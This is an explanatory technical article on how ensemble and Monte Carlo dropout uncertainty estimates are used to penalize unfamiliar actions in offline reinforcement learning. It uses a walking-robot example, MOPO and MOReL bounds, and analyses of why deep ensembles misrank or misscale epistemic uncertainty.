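# Reliability of ensemble and epistemic uncertainty estimates used to penalize unfamiliar actions

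## Background: agents that avoid what they do not know

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect as much numerical reward as possible. An uncertainty penalty discourages the agent from taking unfamiliar actions. Designers estimate how little the training data reveals about each action and subtract an amount proportional to that estimate from the action's reward or value. They use such penalties mainly where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as in medicine, driving and robotics. The estimate usually comes from comparing the predictions of several neural networks, or of one network run repeatedly with random parts switched off. If the estimate is low for an action that will go badly, the penalty does little to prevent it.

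### A robot that has only walked slowly

For example, engineers might have a log of several hours of a four-legged robot walking slowly. They want a faster gait, but they don't want to experiment on the robot because a fall could damage it. The *reward* is a number for each moment that increases with forward speed and drops sharply for a fall. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action (targets for the joints) in each state (joint angles, speeds, the tilt of the body). A *dynamics model* is a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. By feeding its predictions back in as inputs, the engineers get a *rollout*, a simulated stretch of walking. They can train the policy on thousands of rollouts without running the robot.

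Researchers often call such a model a *world model*, especially when it works from images. People now also use the term for video generators and much else, but *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrower definition relevant here, a learned predictor of the next state together with a predictor of the reward. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Some agents use a value function instead of a dynamics model, and many use both.

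*Offline reinforcement learning* is learning from a fixed log, with no new trials. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as answering "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the log has to do something the log does not contain. The *support* of the data is the region of states and actions that the log covers. Slow gaits lie inside it, but a fast leap is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it lies outside the distribution the data came from. The model still returns a prediction for the leap, since a network returns an output for any input. If it predicts an upright landing two meters ahead and a very high reward, the log contains nothing that contradicts the prediction.

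### Why maximizing finds the errors

A model that is wrong about unfamiliar actions will underrate some and overrate others. These errors do not cancel, because the policy favors the overrated actions and ignores the underrated ones. Suppose a hundred unfamiliar gaits each have a true reward of 1, and the model's errors are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The policy will choose the gait with the highest predicted reward, which will be about 3.5. That is about 2.5 too high, even though the model is unbiased on average.

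A robot free to experiment would try the leap, fall, and add the fall to its data. Levine and colleagues explain that an offline learner cannot correct itself this way. With value functions, errors also build up during training, because each update uses the function's own estimates for actions the policy would choose next. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a simulated running robot's actual return first rose and then dropped sharply as training went on. More data did not generally prevent the drop.

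This drift toward rewarding errors is called *model exploitation*. In the classic example, from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network on random play in a level of the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the network's imitation of the game. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With the imitation at its least random setting, the agent survived there for an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps. In the real game it averaged 193, slightly worse than the 210 of a random policy. Making the imitation more random helped a good deal. At the best setting, the agent averaged 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

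*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal in which one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower under the true dynamics. For environments with finitely many states and actions, it proves that such a reversal exists for practically every imperfect model, provided the set of policies is rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction. The exceptions are models that preserve the whole ordering of policies and cases where all policies score the same. Restricting attention to near-optimal policies does not prevent such reversals.

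The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it or that it will be large. A second result in the same work bounds the size of reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest gap between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones, measured in total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1). If the effective planning horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ) steps, one policy cannot be better than another by more than ε under the model and worse by more than ε under the true dynamics. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, that limit is ten steps. At the same ε, planning ten times further ahead under this bound requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

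Results from one easy task support the role of the horizon. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that looks only a few steps ahead and replans at every step. When the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed little. Model exploitation is therefore not inevitable, and a robot that imagines a hundred steps ahead is much more exposed to it than one that checks its actual state at each step.

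### Why designers penalize unfamiliar actions

Forbidding everything outside the support of the data, the bluntest remedy, can rule out much better policies. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trained policies to make a simulated cheetah jump as well as run, using data recorded while it was learning only to run. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. Three methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behavior scored between 17 and 1,070. A policy trained in a learned model with a penalty on uncertainty scored 4,017. Training in a model without the penalty scored 2,971, which also beat the best recorded episode, but its results varied widely from run to run.

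A good cautious agent departs from its training data only where its model is still accurate. Designers therefore scale the penalty with the model's estimated error, subtracting some multiple of that estimate from the reward for each simulated step.

The walking robot has a real counterpart in *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), where policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal D were trained inside a learned model, with disagreement among five networks as the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the learned model but collided with things or failed to walk on the dynamics it was supposed to imitate. At 2.0 or more, the robot often stood still. A weight of 1.0 produced a working gait. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) did the same with their own model of the robot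 and found that the gap between the reward in the learned model and the reward in simulation shrank as the penalty grew. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward in the learned model also fell, and a policy that stands still has a small gap too.

The penalty works only if the uncertainty estimate rises where the agent is about to be badly wrong. If the estimate stays low for the leap, the leap keeps its high score. The leap is easy to picture because it is plainly unlike the data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner takes it. Several networks working from the same incomplete state could easily agree that the path is clear.

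### Two kinds of uncertainty

The penalty should respond to *epistemic uncertainty*, which is due to what the model has not learned and which more data could remove. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is due to randomness that the model's inputs cannot resolve. The robot's ignorance about leaping is epistemic. If it has crossed loose gravel a thousand times and its feet still slip unpredictably, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and a penalty on it would steer the robot away from ground it has thoroughly explored. (There may be good reasons to avoid gravel, but unfamiliarity is not one of them.)

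The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can turn apparent noise into structure it could learn. If the robot had a camera that could see each stone, part of its uncertainty about the gravel would change from aleatoric to epistemic.

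Researchers also disagree about what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed its candidate models to two, which predict opposite outcomes with certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means how many remain. Most penalties use disagreement, largely because it is easy to compute.

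An *ensemble* is a set of networks, often about five, trained on the same task with different random starting points or different samples of the data. Engineers use the spread of the networks' predictions for an action to estimate epistemic uncertainty, on the theory that training on data about similar actions would have made the predictions more alike.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Engineers run it many times on the same input, randomly switching off different internal units each time, and use the spread of the outputs as an estimate of the network's uncertainty.

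### Ranking and scale

An estimate has the right *ranking* if it orders actions correctly from smallest error to largest, and the right *scale* if its size matches the size of the error. In the invented numbers below, which describe five actions for the walking robot, the estimate orders the errors perfectly but is ten times too small.

| Action | Predicted reward | True reward | Actual error | Estimated error | Predicted reward minus estimate |
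|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow step | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Slow turn | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.18 |
| Brisk walk | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Trot | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| Leap | 6.0 | −4.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

After the subtraction, the leap still scores highest by a wide margin, so the robot chooses it and falls. A larger penalty weight can fix this. If the engineers multiply the estimate by ten before subtracting it, the brisk walk scores highest, and it is in fact the best choice. The leap still scores highest at any weight below 3.75, and the robot chooses its slow step at any weight above 25. As a general rule, Yu and colleagues recommend a larger weight if the estimate understates the true error and a smaller one if it greatly overstates it. They also concede that their estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees".

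The factor of ten is hard to find. The engineers can measure errors on slow gaits by holding back part of the log, but they have no record of a leap to compare with its prediction. A factor that fits the familiar actions may not fit the leap. Suppose the estimate for the leap were 0.3 and the other four were unchanged. The estimates would still be in the right order, and a weight of ten would still be correct for those four, but the leap would score 3.0, again the highest.

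The raw size of an uncertainty estimate can also depend on settings that have little to do with the robot. When Zymla and colleagues raised the dropout rate, the share of units switched off, from 0.1 to 0.8, the typical uncertainty on the same robot data rose from 0.083 to 0.385. A penalty weight tuned at one rate would be far off at the other.

Researchers usually use the *Spearman correlation* to measure how well the estimates rank actions by error. It is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the errors and the ranks of the estimates. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of actions and d is the difference between an action's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical, as in the table, −1 when they are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

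A common way to check the scale of uncertainty estimates is *one-sigma coverage*, the share of true outcomes that fall within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction. For a calibrated Gaussian (a bell curve whose stated width is correct), coverage is 68%. If the stated width is a tenth of the true width, coverage drops to about 8%. In the table it is zero because every true reward lies ten estimated standard deviations from its prediction. Good coverage does not imply good ranking. An estimator that returned the same suitably chosen number for every action could reach 68%, but subtracting that number from every action's score would not change which action the agent chooses.

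Both measures average over a set of test cases, but an optimizer does not pick an average case. Suppose an estimate ranks a hundred familiar actions in perfect order but wrongly ranks the leap as the safest, when it actually has the largest error. The Spearman correlation over the 101 actions is still 0.94. If 68 of the familiar outcomes fall inside their one-sigma intervals and the leap's does not, coverage is 67%. The robot chooses the leap even though the estimate looks excellent on both measures.

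## How an uncertainty estimate becomes a penalty

Subtracting an error estimate from the reward has a mathematical justification under one demanding condition. Yu and colleagues derived the subtraction for their algorithm, MOPO, by working out how far a policy's return in a learned model can exceed its return in the real environment.

### The gap between model and world

Returns are *discounted*, meaning that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, such as 0.99. The expected return of policy π is η(π) in the world and η̂(π) in the model.

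Imagine running the policy in the model for j steps and then switching to the real world for the rest. With j = 0 this gives the true return, and as j grows it approaches the model's return. Moving the switch one step later changes a single transition, because the model now picks one next state that the world would otherwise have picked. Adding up these changes gives an exact formula:

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ · E[ Σₜ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ) ]

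G(s, a) is the average true value of the next state the model predicts, minus the average true value of the next state the world would produce. The expectation of G is taken over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model, so designers can apply a correction during imagined rollouts without knowing where the policy would go in reality. G also weights errors by their consequences, so misplacing a robot's foot by ten centimeters counts far more beside a ledge than on flat ground.

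Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the true dynamics and the policy's true value function. Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, |G(s, a)| ≤ c · d(s, a), where d is a distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state and c reflects how much the value can vary between states. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, values lie between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), so d can be the total variation distance and c can be r_max/(1 − γ). If the value instead changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, d can be the Wasserstein distance and c can be L. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Yu and colleagues concede that designers generally cannot verify that the value function is this smooth.

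### The penalized reward

The proof now needs an error estimate u with u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) at *every* state and action. Yu and colleagues call such an estimate admissible. They set λ = γc and train the policy on the penalized reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Since λu is at least as large as γG everywhere, the penalized return η̃(π) cannot exceed the true return η(π), whatever the policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalized return. For any other policy π,

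η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π),

where ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along the policy's imagined rollouts. The left inequality is the lower bound just described. The middle one holds because π̂ maximizes the penalized return. The factor of 2 on the right arises because π pays the penalty itself and the model may also have underrated π by as much again.

The policy that generated the logged data should have a small ε, since the model learned from that data. The trained policy therefore cannot do much worse than the logged behavior, and it can do much better if a better policy also stays where the model is accurate.

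### One attractive action with too small an estimate

Suppose u is admissible everywhere except at the leap from the robot example, where it is far too small. The formula for the gap and the middle inequality still hold, as does the right inequality for any policy π that never leaps. But the left inequality, η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂), breaks if the trained policy leaps. It is the only inequality that guarantees a minimum true return for the policy the engineers will run, and maximizing η̃ pushes that policy toward the leap.

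In this example, an agent chooses between a familiar and an unfamiliar action, with all quantities in units of value. The familiar action is worth 1, and the model predicts this correctly. The unfamiliar action is worth −10, but the model predicts 3. An accurate penalty equals the model's error, 13, and lowers the unfamiliar action's score to −10, so the agent chooses the familiar action. A penalty 6.6 times too small, 1.97, lowers the score only to 1.03, so the agent chooses the unfamiliar action.

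Any penalty above 2 would have prevented this, so the uncertainty estimate could have been almost 6.5 times too small. If the model had predicted 10 for the same action, the error would have been 20 and the penalty would have had to exceed 9, so the estimate could have been only about 2.2 times too small. In general, the tolerable factor is (predicted − true)/(predicted − familiar), which falls toward 1 as the predicted value rises, so an agent that searches for high predictions needs more accurate uncertainty estimates than one that doesn't.

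Small shortfalls add up over many steps. If the true distance exceeds u by as much as ε at every step, the lower bound drops by γcε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.01 lowers the bound by 99, and the highest possible return is 100. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) includes a term of the same form for approximation error in its version of the MOPO guarantee.

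### Ending the rollout instead

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a harsher rule, which sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth is guaranteed to be at most a small number α. Known pairs keep their full predicted reward. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns a reward of −κ.

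The return in the altered model is also an approximate lower bound on the true return. If κ equals R_max, the largest possible size of a reward, and the model has the right starting states, the return in the altered model exceeds the true return by at most 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and α = 0.001, this limit is 19.8, which is sizeable when returns range from −100 to 100.

Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and measure disagreement as the largest distance between any two networks' predictions. They compute this disagreement for every logged state-action pair, take its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and set a threshold at μ + βσ, with β tuned for each dataset. When the disagreement at an imagined step exceeds the threshold, they end the rollout and assign a large negative reward.

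A threshold set this way handles uniformly underestimated disagreement better than MOPO's subtraction does. If the networks' disagreement were ten times too small everywhere, the threshold would be ten times smaller too, and the detector would flag the same pairs. But an action whose disagreement falls below the threshold receives no penalty, so the unfamiliar action in the example above would keep its full 3.

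Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold on a simulated one-legged hopper. With the threshold at a tenth of the largest disagreement in the log, the trained policy earned 1,315 in the altered model and 2,082 in the true simulator. With the threshold equal to the largest disagreement, it earned 3,543 in the model and 3,596 in the simulator. At five times the largest disagreement, it earned more in the model (3,246) than in the simulator (3,028), as it did with no detector (3,656 and 2,810). On this task, the altered model underestimated the true return only when the threshold was no higher than the largest disagreement in the log.

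These runs ended when they reached an unknown pair, with no extra negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends the rollout this way, with a reward of zero from then on. This works for the hopper because each further step of progress earns a positive reward, which the agent loses by stopping. In a task where most steps earn a negative reward, stopping early would increase the total reward, so the agent would have an incentive to seek out unknown pairs unless κ were large.

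Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which MOReL forbids. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball et al., 2021) found some support for allowing this. In the rollouts it examined, model errors came in spikes, and predictions often became accurate again afterward.

### Subtracting from the value

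An agent without a dynamics model can apply the same idea to its value function. It scores each action by a *lower confidence bound*, the estimated value minus a margin for error.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains the need for a penalty with a one-step problem. The agent averages the recorded rewards for each action. If individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average over N tries has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The average for an action tried once can easily be a full point too high, while the average for an action tried 100 times is rarely off by more than 0.2. Picking the highest average therefore favors actions with few tries.

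Their remedy subtracts a margin Γ(s, a) at each step of the calculation. With high probability, Γ must be at least as large as the estimation error at all states, actions and steps at once. The loss compared with the best possible policy is then at most 2Σ E[Γ], summed along the path that the best policy would take. Poor coverage of bad actions does no harm if Γ is large enough there. MOPO has the same condition, which fails in the same way if the margin is too small for one overrated action.

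Jin and colleagues can prove that their margin is large enough in some settings. If the rewards and dynamics are linear in a known list of features φ(s, a), they use Γ = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded data, and they give a formula for β. With a separate feature for each state and action, the margin reduces to β/√(N + 1), which shrinks as the number of tries, N, grows. The proof does not apply to a deep network, which learns its own features from the data.

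Many algorithms include the penalty in the learning rule. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one in which each update moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward r + γV(s′) − b, where s′ is the next state, V(s′) is its pessimistic value and b is the penalty. An action that leads to poorly known states therefore inherits part of their penalties. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) gives the corresponding rule for agents with a model, with λU(s, a) in place of b.

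With deep networks, designers usually train several value functions and use their spread. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the score as

Q_LCB(s, a) = mean of the Q-values − β · (standard deviation of the Q-values).

Other algorithms take the lowest value in the ensemble. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is nearly the same as subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean. If the N values behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, their expected minimum is about Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) standard deviations below the mean, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This multiplier, which plays the role of β, is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for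 five hundred, so raising it by adding networks takes a lot of computation.

### What the code computes

The proofs for MOPO and MOReL use a distance between the learned and true dynamics. This distance cannot be computed in practice because the true dynamics are unknown.

Total variation distance also can't distinguish small errors from large ones when the dynamics are deterministic, as they are for the simulated robots used in most experiments in this field. Each state and action then leads to exactly one next state, and a prediction that misses this state by a millimeter has a total variation distance of 1 from the truth, the same as one that misses by a meter. If both methods were applied literally, MOPO's penalty would be the same for almost every action, and MOReL's detector would mark almost everything unknown. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it equals the distance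 between the two states when each distribution is a single state, but it still depends on the true next state, which is unknown.

Implementations therefore use a heuristic instead, a substitution that Lu and colleagues call "a breakdown between theory and practice". In the formulas below, each of N networks predicts a mean next state μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the means.

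| Heuristic | Formula for u(s, a) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted variance, taken as a standard deviation | maxᵢ ‖σᵢ‖ | Yu and colleagues |
| Maximum pairwise difference | maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | Kidambi and colleagues |
| Ensemble standard deviation | √( (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄² ) | Lu and colleagues |

Variants are common. *MOBODY* (2025) takes the standard deviation of seven networks' predictions separately for each component of the state and uses the largest.

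The heuristics measure different things. MOPO uses the largest noise that any network predicts, which is aleatoric uncertainty in principle, and leaves out disagreement between networks. MOReL uses only disagreement. The ensemble standard deviation combines the two, since its square is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means. Suppose three networks predict how far the robot will move, in meters. On well-explored gravel, they all predict 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the leap, they predict 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

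| Heuristic | Gravel | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted variance (as standard deviation) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.82 |

MOPO's heuristic would penalize the gravel twice as heavily as the leap. Such a result is rare with real networks, because the noise they predict also tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the three heuristics ranked errors about equally well.

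Yu and colleagues also trained policies with the true prediction error as the penalty, which they could get from the simulator. On the jumping cheetah, that policy scored 3,819, slightly less than with their own heuristic, while ensemble disagreement gave 3,577. On a standard running dataset, the true error did better, scoring 6,984 against 6,406 for their heuristic and 6,449 for ensemble disagreement. The heuristics evidently worked well enough on these tasks. But even the true error was a distance between states, while the proof requires a bound on lost value, and a small error in the angle of a foot may be enough to cause a fall.

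MOReL's released code also differs from its published algorithm. Lu and colleagues report that the code has no HALT state and calculates the threshold differently. They consider it unclear how much of MOReL's advantage over MOPO comes from its form of pessimism.

When a heuristic replaces the distance used in the proof, the weight λ also loses its theoretical meaning. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the proof with total variation distance sets λ at 99. Yu and colleagues mostly tried weights of 1 and 5 and reported the better result. When Lu and colleagues searched automatically over heuristics, ensemble sizes, rollout lengths and weights, the best weights for twelve datasets ranged from 0.21 to 39.08. A weight tuned for one heuristic doesn't carry over to another, because the heuristics produce values of different sizes. A maximum over networks also tends to grow with the number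 of networks in the ensemble. Kidambi and colleagues set their parameters by running policies in the real environment, in their case a simulator. The engineers with the walking robot cannot do that without risking the falls they want to avoid.

### When a larger weight helps

A larger penalty weight compensates for an uncertainty estimate that is too small by the same factor everywhere, as with the walking robot's five actions. Here, multiplying 1.97 by a weight of 6.6 brings it back to 13.

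Matters change if the factor varies. An agent takes an unfamiliar action when its predicted value minus λu exceeds the value of the familiar one, which is the same as requiring

(predicted − familiar)/u > λ.

The weight is thus the smallest predicted gain per unit of estimated error that the agent will accept. It gives the right choices only if every good action has a higher ratio of predicted gain to estimated error than every bad one. Suppose each of the three unfamiliar actions below is available in a different state, where the alternative is a familiar action worth 1.

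| Action | Predicted value | True value | True error | Estimated error | Shortfall | Weights that give the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | none | below 2 |
| B | 3 | −10 | 13 | 1.97 | 6.6 times | above 1.02 |
| C | 6 | −10 | 16 | 2.00 | 8 times | above 2.5 |

No single weight works for all three. At a weight of 1.5, the agent correctly accepts A and rejects B, but it also accepts C and loses 11 compared with the familiar action. At 3, it correctly rejects B and C but also rejects A. The estimates rank the three errors correctly, so the only problem is that their scale varies. If all three had been 6.6 times too small, any weight between about 2.1 and 13.2 would have produced the right choices.

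A designer might accept the loss of A and choose a high weight, but the weight needed depends on the worst action the policy can find. If the networks happened to agree closely about C, giving an estimate of 0.01, the weight would have to exceed 500. At that weight, the agent would reject A even if A's estimated error were as small as 0.004. The designer could not tell from the log whether a weight of 3 was enough or 500 was needed.

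## Why ensemble members agree or disagree far from the data

A penalty based on disagreement fails when the networks agree about a bad action. Networks trained on the same log agree about slow steps because they learn the same targets for them. The log has no targets for leaps, so whether the networks agree about a leap depends on their random starting weights, how networks of that type extrapolate, and the errors they share.

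### How a deep ensemble is trained

Most designers use some version of the *deep ensemble*, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed as a simple alternative to more elaborate statistical methods. They train several copies of a network, five by default, on the same full dataset. Each copy starts from its own random weights and receives the data in its own random order. For a task such as predicting the robot's next state, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimizes the average over recorded outcomes y of

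½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The right-hand term penalizes errors made with a small predicted variance, and the left-hand term penalizes predicting a large variance everywhere. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' means. Disagreement is the variance of those means, and the ensemble standard deviation combines it with the variances that the networks predict.

Older ensembles trained each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results, which they attribute to each resample containing only about 63% of the distinct examples. Their members therefore differ only in starting weights and data order. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the spread then comes entirely from randomness in training and doesn't reflect how predictions would change with a different log. The paper also reports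 that in networks retrained on resampled data, randomness in training contributed more to the variation than the choice of data did, so leaving out resampling may matter less than it seems.

The raw spread can be much too small even on familiar data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to predict a song's release year from its audio, using only squared error, so the networks output no variance of their own. Intervals built from the spread to contain 80% of the true years contained 20%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the spread was about a fifth of the right size. Part of that gap is aleatoric, since songs that sound alike can come from different years.

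### What an exact posterior would report

The usual standard for judging an ensemble's uncertainty is a *Bayesian posterior*. The designer starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible models, and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the models that fit the data better. The spread of the reweighted models' predictions is the epistemic uncertainty that the prior and the data imply, so a poor prior gives a poor estimate. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a deep network, but for a linear model both the posterior and the ensemble have exact formulas.

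*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) compares the two. A model predicts x·w for an input x with d features, where w is a list of d weights. It is trained on fewer than d noise-free examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix X and whose outcomes form a list y. Each ensemble member starts from random weights w₀ with standard deviation α, and gradient descent then reduces its squared error.

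Every step of gradient descent changes w by a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xw), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training can therefore change w only within the *span* of the data, the set of directions that combinations of training inputs can produce. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector outside the span. The final weights are

w = Pw₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The term containing y is the same for every member, and Pw₀ is left over from each member's own random initialization. At a new input x, the members' predictions differ only in x·Pw₀, so the variance across the ensemble is α²‖Px‖².

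Suppose that the true weights also come from a bell curve, with standard deviation τ in every direction. The data determine only the part of the true weights inside the span, so the posterior variance at x is τ²‖Px‖², the same formula with τ in place of α.

For example, suppose the two features are forward speed and leap height, and the log contains one example, the input (1, 0) with outcome 2. Every member learns a weight of 2 for speed and keeps its random starting weight for height. For a leap with input (1, 3), each member predicts 2 plus three times its starting weight for height. If starting weights have a standard deviation of α = 0.1, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. The true outcome is 2 plus three times the true weight for height, so if true weights have a standard deviation of τ = 1, the outcome has a standard deviation of 3. The ensemble's spread is therefore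 ten times too small, and adding members only makes the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

The ranking is still perfect, because the ensemble spread and the posterior uncertainty both grow with ‖Px‖. A penalty weight ten times larger would fix the problem. In a linear model, uncertainty depends on ‖Px‖ rather than on distance from the data. At (5, 0), five times the recorded speed, the ensemble spread and the posterior uncertainty are both correctly zero.

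But engineers choose α to make training run smoothly, while τ describes the world. Young trained ensembles of 256 members with 60 features and 20 examples, varying α over a range of roughly 300 to 1. The measured variance followed the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and it equaled the posterior variance only where α happened to equal τ. (Randomized priors, one of the proposed repairs, set the initial variation deliberately.)

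The perfect ranking also depends on τ being the same in every direction. Suppose the robot has a third feature, sideways tilt, which is also always zero in the log. Suppose too that the true weight has a standard deviation of 10 for height and 0.1 for tilt. The ensemble's spread is 0.1 for one unit of either feature. This matches the true standard deviation for tilt but is a hundred times too small for height, so no single penalty weight suits both.

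### From linear models to networks

Very wide networks trained on squared error behave almost like linear models, which lets Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, extend the analysis. In the limit of infinite width, a trained member computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the random function that the network computed before training, f₀(X) is its values at the training inputs, and Q(x) describes how corrections at those inputs carry over to x. Only f₀ differs between members. Near the data, the correction cancels it and the members agree. Far from the data, part of f₀ usually survives, and the members disagree.

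The recorded outcomes y have no effect on the variance in this limit. Suppose two logs contain the same states and actions, but one robot responded smoothly and the other lurched. The members of each log's ensemble would disagree by exactly the same amount about the leap, even though an extrapolation from the lurching robot's log deserves less trust. At finite width, some terms in the variance depend on the outcomes, but they shrink in proportion to one over the width.

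Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, studied networks of ordinary size. They looked for small changes to a network's weights that barely affect its training loss and calculated how far those changes would move the prediction at a new input. On four small datasets, the calculated movement correlated with the spread of predictions across twenty separately trained networks, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.87. This fits the linear picture, in which disagreement at x measures how loosely the data constrain the networks' predictions there.

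Ensemble members can have little freedom to disagree even where there are no data. Madras and colleagues trained twenty networks on noisy samples of the curve sin 4x, taken from x between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of the data. They agreed more closely in the gap between 0 and 1, which also had no data, because many networks join two stretches of data in a similar way. If a robot's log contained a slow walk and a fast run, an ensemble could easily agree about the untested gaits in between, including any that would topple the robot.

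### What more of the same data cannot reveal

Young also constructs a case in which disagreement disappears. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and inputs can come from two regions. In region 0, the label is a fair coin flip whatever J is, while in region 1 it matches J 90% of the time. All the data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

A label's *entropy* measures how evenly probability is divided among its possible outcomes. When J is unknown, the entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Knowing J lowers it to 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the epistemic uncertainty. A few labels from region 1 would remove most of this uncertainty, but even a million more from region 0 would leave it unchanged.

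This complicates the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can remove. More recordings of slow walking may never reduce uncertainty about a leap. Rare examples may not help much either. If one sample in 10,000 comes from region 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 samples.

The ensemble members here are networks trained on many such problems, each with a new J, to predict the label in region 1 from the data in region 0. Those data contain no information about J, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is always 50%. Young proves that if training brings every member to this unique best prediction, their disagreement falls to zero, whatever the size of the ensemble. A faithful sample from the posterior would instead contain some members predicting 10% and others 90%.

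Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. He measured disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. This difference should have been 0.368, but it was 0.231 after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000.

Each network predicts 50%, which is correct given its data, so none is overconfident and each would pass any calibration test. But because they all agree, the uncertainty looks aleatoric. A detector like MOReL's would not flag the action. MOPO's heuristic could still penalize it, but would not distinguish ignorance about a leap from the randomness of loose gravel.

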